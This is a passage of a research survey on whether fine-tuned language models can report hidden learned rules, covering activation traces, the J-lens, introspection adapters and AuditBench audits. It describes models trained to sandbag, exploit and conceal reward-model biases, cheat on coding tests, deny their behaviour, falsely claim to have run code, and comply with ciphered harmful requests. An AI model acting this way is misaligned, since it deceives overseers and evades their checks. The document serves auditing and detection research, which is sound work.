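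Removing one behaviour's direction from the other's vector made little difference to self-reports. When a model was given a vector for risky choices and then asked about its code, it gave the self-report for insecure code only 18–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models adopt separate self-aware "personas" in different contexts rather than having a unified self-awareness.

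### Self-knowledge or a prominent concept

The results also fit the raised-topic explanation, in which training merely makes a concept prominent. Two of the test questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?", had one-word answers. A vector that favoured the word "risk" would produce the right answer to the first question even if the model had no information about its own choices.

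Suppose that adding the vector raises the log-odds of answering "risk" instead of "safety" by 2, whoever the question is about. If the original model answers "risk" 50% of the time when asked about itself, the vector raises this to 88%. If it answers "risk" 10% of the time when asked about a cautious bank, the vector should raise that too, to 45%. Knowledge of its own choices would give the model no reason to answer differently about the bank.

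Bozoukov and colleagues don't report asking the models about anyone else, or how the untrained models answered. Their tests with the wrong vector partly make up for the lack of answers from untrained models. A vector for another behaviour gave rates of 10–22%, so the wording of the questions alone can't explain the higher rates for the right vector, but a prominent concept still could.

The word game is harder to explain this way. A vector that simply made the word "ring" likelier would cause the model to say it during the game and lose. A model that plays well and also names the word when asked must be able to withhold it during the game. However, Bozoukov and colleagues measured only how often models with fixed vectors gave the right self-reports, not how often they won. Some of their questions also revealed the word, including one that told the model that the user had said "Ring" and asked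 how it felt.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) proposes a connection between self-report in fine-tuned models and experiments in which researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. Self-report sometimes survives when training adds only a vector, so the mechanism may be similar in both cases. A fine-tuned model would be like one with a permanently injected thought that it can report when asked.

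On this view, a prominent concept and self-knowledge partly overlap, because the model would correctly report something about its own state, though only that a concept is active. "Risk" happens to be a good description of a model that always takes risks, but for the digit model, a report of "questions" would give at most half the rule, and a report of "digits" would leave out what the model does about them.

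### Traces that an outsider can read

If training leaves a constant vector, it should be visible even on text that has nothing to do with the task. Minder and colleagues looked for one in 33 fine-tuned models. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model and its original, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

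They then read words off this average difference and also added it to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector.

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and doubling returns. Another model had trained only on lists of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. Its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", none of which appeared in its training data.

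To measure how informative these traces were, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With the traces and five prompts to try on the models, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It had more trouble with the details, reaching one of the two highest grades on a five-point scale for 30% of models with the traces and 1% without.

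The traces seem to exist because all the training examples have something in common, and keeping that shared feature constantly active helps the model predict them. When the researchers reset the activations along δ̄ to their original values, the models became worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested this way became better at predicting unrelated text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces much weaker. When there was as much unrelated text as original training text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the general aim. In one small Llama model, adding a tenth as much unrelated text removed the trace, but that model also learned less of what the researchers wanted to teach it. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

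Hidden-rule datasets are often mixed in the same way. In the Harry Potter dataset, about 90% of the examples were ordinary instructions, so there was little for a constant vector to pick up. None of the 33 models had learned a rule with a trigger, and an average over ordinary text could easily miss one. If a share p of the texts contain the condition, the average difference is

δ̄ = p·δ_C + (1 − p)·δ_not-C

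If the fine-tuned model differs from the original only when the condition holds, the trace in the average has a twentieth of its full strength at p = 0.05 and practically vanishes when the condition is a rare phrase. If training instead added a constant vector at every token, like the one Wang and colleagues trained for the trigger task, the vector would appear in the average at full strength, because it is present whether or not the condition holds. But it might be unreadable, since it serves to match a key rather than to favour a word.

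As with the traces Khilar found in weights, the model may be unable to use information that an outsider can read, because it has no access to the difference between itself and the original model.

### The part of a model that it can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, set out to find which internal states a model can report. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, refines the logit lens. Instead of skipping the later layers, it estimates their typical effect. The researchers made tiny changes to the activation at some layer ℓ mathematically and calculated how the final activations changed, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 varied prompts:

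J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt without representing that word in general.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small combinations of directions can produce. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

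To test whether reports depend on the J-space, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", a model that would have answered "Soccer" answered "Rugby". Swapping any representation of the two sports could have the same effect, so they also built a vector for each concept by a different method and split it in two. The part inside the J-space contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping that part brought the new item into the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers kept the J-space fixed.

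The same model could use information without representing it in the J-space. In one experiment, it continued a text with lines about 46 characters long and started new lines in the right places. The J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens and the model answered "46". The same swap changed this answer to "65".

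The result was similar for grammar. When the model was asked for the next word of a sentence that required an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. "Adjective" did appear when the model was asked what part of speech the next word would be.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length result to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can guess where an object is but say they see nothing. The comparison is partly right, because in both cases information guides behaviour without being reported. But the model could report the line length as soon as it was asked, whereas people with blindsight can't report seeing the object even when asked.

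A model's ability to report its internal states also depends on a few components that matter little for ordinary prediction. Switching off the 1% of attention units in the relevant layers that best passed on J-space content cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next word at only 5% of positions.

### Where a learned rule would lie

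These experiments suggest how the digit model could follow its rule without being able to state it. The digit in "Suggest a dinner for 4" could affect the reply the way line length affects line breaks, without "digit" entering the J-space. A probe would then detect the digit, and steering would confirm that it caused the closing question, even though the model could not report the digit's influence.

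It is less clear whether asking the model about the digit rule would bring the rule into the J-space, as asking about line length did. In the line-length case, the text was in the prompt, so the model could work out the length again when needed. The digit rule is in the weights, not in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues did not test a rule that a model had learned only from examples.

The closest case was a model from an earlier study, trained to believe that reward models, the programs that score responses during training, have certain biases. It had learned to exploit these biases, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its answers, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?", but showed neither word in a comparison model. In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens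 showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" before ordinary coding answers.

These results show that training can leave reportable concepts active on unrelated prompts. But the second model had been trained on documents describing the cheating, and the words already appeared after that stage, before it had been rewarded for cheating. A model trained only on replies with closing questions would have had no such descriptions to draw on. The word "bias" is also too general to lead an auditor to look for chocolate.

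The depth at which a rule acts may matter too. In Claude, the J-space had meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Wang's best layers in Gemma were at about 4% of the depth for 3x + 2, 33% for Tokyo and 48% for risk. The risk direction was the only one in that range and the only one that was readable. The two models differ and three cases are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that an early vector becomes reportable only after later layers have processed it.

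A tester could use the J-lens to look for the digit rule while the model reads a message. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) computes a score by adding up the probabilities the lens gives to a group of related words, then measures how well this score predicts a model's behaviour. For the digit model, one group might contain "digit", "number" and "numeral". If the score predicted when the fine-tuned model would close with a question, the tester could remove the directions for those words and see whether the questions stopped. If they continued, the model would be applying the rule outside the J-space. The original model would need the same test, because it may represent numbers this way whenever it reads them.

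Gurnee and colleagues point out that the J-lens lists separate concepts but not the relations between them, so even a clear result would not show how a rule's condition is linked to its response. The J-lens could list "digit" and "question" both for a model that asks a question when there is a digit and for one that asks a question unless there is a digit.

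## Training models to report what they have learned

If a model has information about its rule but never states the rule, training might teach it to. Several research groups have tried this with a reporting adapter, a LoRA adapter trained to make a fine-tuned model describe its learned behaviour. They freeze the fine-tuned model and train only the adapter.

All these methods rely on the same reasoning. If an adapter gets a model to state a behaviour that never came up in the adapter's own training, the answer must come from the fine-tuned weights, because the adapter can't have supplied it. If the adapter is also small, it seems to have done little more than connect what the model already knew to what it says, which would mean the model had lacked only verbal access. GPT-3 stayed poor at stating its rules after training on explanations, but those explanations covered only ten kinds of rule,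 while the newer methods train on hundreds or thousands of models, each with its own behaviour.

### One adapter for thousands of models

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. The name refers to the difference ("diff") between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of one model, each to bring up a particular topic only in response to a trigger. One version brought up the NBA, the American basketball league, when a message began with a code starting with 432, and otherwise replied normally.

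They then trained a single reporting adapter A on 4,660 of these versions by minimising

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

Here Mᵢ + A is the ith version with the adapter attached, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the right answer. Because the question and the adapter are the same for every version, the adapter can do better than guessing only by making the answer depend on the fine-tuned weights.

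The researchers tested the adapter on the remaining 100 versions, whose topics were new to it, and left the trigger out of the question. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. A second model that tried to guess the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that none of the training versions had. So a trained adapter can bring out a rule's response even when the question doesn't contain the trigger.

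However, the adapter learned to give only one kind of report. The researchers also fine-tuned models on news stories, with 100 stories about the same event for each model, and trained another adapter to state the headline behind the stories. Neither adapter was any use on the other's models:

| Average score, Qwen3-4B | Models with a hidden topic | Models trained on news |
|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 1.25 |
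| News adapter | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The method also failed to report conditions. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three-digit code that triggered each version's behaviour, instead of reporting the topic. It got none of 100 codes right on any of the five base models they tried. Guessing would give 0.5 correct answers in 500, and the 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 500 runs up to 0.8%, so the adapter had learned next to nothing. Most models that fail to report a condition were never trained to do so, but this adapter was trained on thousands of examples.

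Goel and colleagues suggest that an adapter can find the topic by setting off a weak form of the response, but can find the code only by running the model's trigger detector backwards. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" for one secret password. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but working out the password may be very hard. They admit that this is partly speculation. A code of three random digits is also unusually meaningless. An adapter might more easily find a condition like "contains a digit", which is a concept the model already has.

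### A wider range of behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make adapters that were less narrow than the earlier ones. They built 682 models in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. One model added errors when asked to fix spelling, another always chose the cheapest home, and a third played down fire risks. The objective is the same as before, except that the questions also vary. The answers are first-person descriptions, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

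An adapter trained this way tends to make up plausible behaviours, so the researchers added a second stage. They held back a tenth of the behaviours, had the adapter describe them, and used a judge model to score each description from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over descriptions of the same model that scored at least 2 points lower. This made its reports more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

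Adapters worked better on larger models. On new behaviours from familiar categories, adapters trained without the second stage produced correct descriptions in 37.7% of answers from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and in 77.3% from one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Larger models may hold more information that an adapter can bring out, but their adapters are also larger, and the models themselves are better at writing.

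The grading was fairly generous. The judge's instructions count "I have issues with response length" as a correct description of a model whose answers are too long. An answer could therefore pass without getting the direction of a behaviour right, and the scores are little evidence of whether a model could state its condition.

### AuditBench

The best-known test of such methods is AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly promoting Russia's interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model to deny it afterwards. A language model acting as an investigator questions each model with the help of an auditing tool and makes ten guesses about what is wrong.

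The investigator had the right answer among its guesses 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The best tool that used the model's internal activations was an activation oracle, a separate model trained to describe activations in words, which gave 44%. Shenoy and colleagues write that their method substantially outperforms the others, but a lead of six percentage points is about three of the 56 models.

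The adapter also had some success with models very different from those it was trained on. Nine models refused harmful requests in plain text but complied when the requests were written in a secret code, or cipher. Another model used the adapter's answers to write lists of five guesses about each of the nine, and 57.8% of these lists included the failure to refuse harmful requests. The adapter never mentioned ciphers. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, and a model trained only on replies gets no practice at writing users' messages.

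Another model had 52 habits that all served one aim: exploiting the supposed biases of reward models. Across 100 questions, it named 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It had learned one of the 16 by generalising rather than through direct training. But the model never stated the aim. The adapter had been trained on models with one behaviour each, and on descriptions of what those models did rather than why, so its training included no examples of naming a common purpose. An auditor would still have to work out what connected the habits.

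The worst weakness is false alarms. When the researchers attached the adapter to the original Llama, it often reported behaviours from its own training set that Llama does not have. False alarms also make correct reports less informative. Two models from the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately underperform on some tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to expose them reliably. The adapter claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these two, and in 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that don't sandbag. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a model sandbags, one such answer should raise the estimate to

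(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

That is a useful lead, but it is far from conclusive. The claims were also wrong about the circumstances. They mostly described the kind of sandbagging in the adapter's training set, in which a model does badly on one subject unless the user gives a password.

### An adapter made for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each model they audit. Their Stabilized Adapter for self-Report needs no collection of example models, but it does need the data that the audited model was fine-tuned on. It starts from a behaviour direction v, which they get by averaging the model's activations at the end of prompts from that data and subtracting the average for ordinary prompts. The adapter then minimises

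L = L_CE + L_A + 10·L_S

The first term, L_CE, is the usual loss on the next token. It trains the model to answer general questions about itself with openings like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which fit any behaviour. The second term keeps the behaviour direction active while the model answers:

L_A = average over layers of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

If an activation h has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with v, the layer adds 0.15 to the loss. The layer adds nothing when the similarity is 0.2 or more, so training pushes activations towards v only until they reach that threshold.

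The third term is there because a model pushed towards "French" may simply start speaking French. The researchers took pairs of answers with the same content, one describing a style in plain English and the other written in that style, and calculated the direction s that separates the two kinds. The term

L_S = average over layers of max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

penalises the model when it drifts from describing towards doing, where τ is a threshold set for each layer. All three terms proved necessary on a model that switches to French after a rare marker. In a version of the experiment with a fixed amount of training, the full method gave clear English reports in 16.6% of answers. Without the second term the figure fell to 4.8%, and without the third to 5.2%. Without the first, 498 of 500 answers were in French.

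The researchers compared their adapter with the introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The mean hit rate was 0.66 for their adapter and 0.39 for the introspection adapter, or 0.65 and 0.39 if the version with no hidden behaviour is left out. The measure is lenient because a method with an independent 20% chance of being right in each answer would score 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67.

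The introspection adapter's scores varied widely, from 1.00 on a model that slips French phrases into English replies to 0.00 on one that switches to French entirely. When it failed, it seldom gave a harmless reply. Across all eight models, 59% of its answers described a behaviour the model didn't have, compared with 29% for the stabilized adapter. These percentages are based on a judge model's labels. By independent raters' labels, the introspection adapter invented behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as the stabilized adapter, rather than about twice as often.

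The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could read instead, but Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that a model may learn more than its data suggest. One of their models, trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions, also gave false answers to direct questions of any kind in some contexts. With the adapter, it said things like "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true." The judge model classed 420 of 500 such answers as correct reports of the broader behaviour, but none of the answers given with the introspection adapter. However, independent raters agreed with the judge on only about 30% of the reports it had called broad. If the same share held for this model, about 126 of the 420 would remain.

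These reports also leave out conditions or make them up. A model that correctly reported switching languages might wrongly add that it does so when the user greets it in Spanish. The researchers score only the behaviour and acknowledge that their method does not recover the rule behind it.

### Reports that arrive with the behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested whether their adapter merely repeats the training data. They saved the French-switching model at five points during fine-tuning, trained a new adapter for each, and compared the hit rate with the compliance score m, which here measured how much more French the model used with the marker than without it. The data were the same each time, so if the adapter were repeating them, the hit rate should not change as fine-tuning progressed.

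At the first two points, m was 0.00 and 0.26, and the hit rate was at most 0.08. At the last three, m was at least 0.70 and the hit rate was above 0.50. With 100 questions at each point, chance cannot explain a difference that large. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned and not only on the data.

The researchers describe this as a threshold, but none of the five points had an m between 0.26 and 0.70, so the hit rate may have risen steadily in between. They also tested only one behaviour. The fully trained version of this model already described its behaviour in response to 27 of the 100 questions without any adapter, which makes it a less useful test of whether an adapter can give a model the ability to describe its behaviour.

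The test also can't show whether the model is expressing something it knows or the method is extracting something the model doesn't know. Before the model learns to switch to French, its activations contain no information about switching, so reports would appear at the same point in either case.

### Whether the adapter reads what the model cannot

A reporting adapter trains on many fine-tuned models with the right description of each, so it could learn to translate the traces of fine-tuning into words, much as a doctor who has studied thousands of brain scans may be able to tell a patient something about the patient's own brain. The doctor's report wouldn't show that the patient already knew what it said. The adapter's reports come out in the first person because it sits inside the model, but the training objective rewards translating these traces just as much as unlocking the model's own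 knowledge.

Goel and colleagues argue that any information about a weight difference must be internal to the model. This is a good reason to doubt that the adapter gets its answers from the prompt, but an outside decoder would also use internal information. They leave open whether their adapter mainly interprets weights or activations.

Shenoy and colleagues believe that their adapters bring out an ability the model already has. Their best evidence comes from much smaller adapters on Qwen3-14B. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as the full one. A single fixed vector, added to one layer and the same for every model and question, raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate with no adapter. One vector can hardly encode a scheme for translating hundreds of different traces into words, so the rest of the model must do most of the translating. But the rate with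 no adapter is low, so 2.38 times that rate is still well below what the full adapter achieves, and the full adapter may make up the difference by learning to decode the traces itself.

They also used the logit lens on a model that adds a safety warning to every sentence. When they asked the model about itself without the rank-1 adapter, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in its middle layers but faded before the last layers. With the adapter, the words persisted to the end and the model named the behaviour. We would expect this if the adapter removed an obstacle to reporting. But this is only one example, and fine-tuning can leave readable words in a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the model.

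Another experiment may count against a decoder that reads weight differences, but it lacks a control for chance. The researchers took two AuditBench models as starting points and trained an adapter on further fine-tuned versions of each. Every version had the AuditBench behaviour, and the adapter was not trained to report it. When attached to the starting models, the adapters named the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, up from zero with no adapter. But these adapters make up behaviours, so the zero rate doesn't show how often they would name the right one by chance. Attaching them to a model that lacks the behaviour would measure this.

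One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's results supports the view that the introspection adapter acts as a decoder. When they trained a model to insert French phrases using a LoRA adapter of rank 64 instead of 16, with a few other changes to the settings, the introspection adapter's hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. The stabilized adapter scored between 0.61 and 0.81 however they had taught the behaviour, so the information was still in the model. This change should have mattered less if the introspection adapter simply let models report what they knew. It seems more likely that the adapter had learned to read information in one format.

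The stabilized adapter has a different problem, since its training pushes the model towards a direction the researchers extracted. A model pushed towards "French" may talk about French whether or not it ever switches to it, which is the raised-topic explanation again. As a control, they rotated all the behaviour directions at random, keeping their lengths and the angles between them. The adapter then produced no correct reports in 500 answers, so the particular direction matters. Their ablations don't push the original model towards the same direction, which would be a more telling control. If that model also claimed to switch to French, the report would come from the direction and not from anything the model knew about itself.

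The adapter might also report what was in the training data rather than what the model does. Shenoy and colleagues took precautions against this, such as removing explicit mentions of a rule from the replies and adding near misses. But some of their models, especially those with rare habits, never displayed the behaviour they were trained on, and the adapter still learned to report it. Leaving those models out of the adapter's training made little difference to its scores. A useful test would be to score the adapter separately on new models that were trained on a behaviour but did not acquire it. If the adapter still reported the behaviour, it would be describing the training data rather than what the model had learned to do.

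The most direct test would be to train a separate model on the same fine-tuned models and descriptions, let it read their activations, and see whether it does as well as the introspection adapter inside them. The activation oracle scored 44% on AuditBench and the introspection adapter scored 59%, but this comparison doesn't provide that test because the two were trained differently. Li and colleagues found that Llama's predecessor described Llama's activations about as well as Llama did, so a suitable separate model might match the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters achieve introspection in Binder's sense, and they leave the question to future work.

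The fine-tuned model and the adapter produce the report together, even if no outside reader could match it. The digit model alone would still fail to name its rule. A tester would need more than a correct description to credit the combined system with explicit knowledge. One of Shenoy's adapters, also trained on yes-or-no questions, could say whether a model had a given behaviour with over 90% accuracy, which is a form of recognition. Using the rule in another task is a harder requirement. An adapter that had learned only to produce descriptions would not help the digit model combine its rule with a new fact, as in the Oslo example.

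### Models that know and conceal

Some models, like the one that Cywiński and colleagues trained to deny knowing the user's sex, fail to report something because they have learned to hide it. Getting such a model to tell the truth shows that it has become more candid, but doesn't show that it has gained access to anything new, because it already used the secret in answering other questions.

Self-report fine-tuning has the same limit. It trains a model to admit factual mistakes in its earlier answers, in the hope that it will also admit to hidden goals. But if the goal was in the model's instructions, the model could read it there, so a confession doesn't show whether models can report rules they learned from examples.

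AuditBench doesn't separate a model's unwillingness to report its behaviour from its inability to do so. All its models were trained to deny their behaviour, and half had first learned it from synthetic documents, which are invented texts describing the behaviour. When an adapter gets one of these models to report its behaviour, it may only be undoing the denial. The models that learned from sample conversations are closer to hidden-rule fine-tuning, but the denial training affects them too. A tester could separate the effects by questioning each model before the denial training. If the model already describes its behaviour then, a later success with an adapter shows that the model has become willing to report it. Otherwise, the adapter must have given the model access to what it learned or decoded the weights.

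Training for candour can also produce confessions too general to be informative. In Split Personality Training, a second adapter takes over after the model has answered and reviews the answer as an "honest persona". Kutsyk and Zieliński tried a version of it on their French-switching model. Their judge model marked the answers to 44 of 100 questions as hits, but none of those answers mentioned French. They included such admissions as behaving differently for different topics, which is true of nearly any model. When the researchers required a mention of French, the stabilized adapter's hits fell only from 90 to 85.

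### Measuring how fast a model relearns

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test a model for a hidden behaviour without asking it any questions. They train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere. Psychologists have used a similar measure of memory since the nineteenth century, when they found that people relearn forgotten lists faster than they learn new ones.

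The score compares limited training with full training:

R = (behaviour after training a share p of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them)

For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run, though it showed no sign of this on the researchers' test prompts. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had failed to find in the model. If p is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, every model learns everything and the difference disappears.

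Some behaviours may be easier to learn than others, which could also explain the result for Qwen. To control for this, the researchers compared seven AuditBench models with the original Qwen3-14B on the same behaviours, using examples related but not identical to each hidden behaviour. At intermediate values of p, the AuditBench models learned the examples more readily than the original did. Training a model to deny a behaviour evidently did not remove this advantage.

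The method doesn't translate anything into words, so it needs no outside decoder, but it also gives no evidence of verbal access. It measures a disposition, and a model could relearn quickly without being able to describe what it was relearning. An auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour before using the method, whereas a reporting adapter can suggest one. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

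An auditor can use the method without knowing the condition, but the method doesn't reveal it. A researcher could train both the digit model and the original model to end their responses with a question after messages that contain no digits. If the digit model learned faster, the researcher would detect its habit of asking questions but not what triggers it. To look for the condition, the researcher could compare how fast the digit model learns to ask questions after Roman numerals and after names of colours. If it learned much faster with Roman numerals, and the original model did not, its rule would probably involve numbers. Kane and colleagues' experiments vary the response but not the condition, so they don't show whether this comparison would work.
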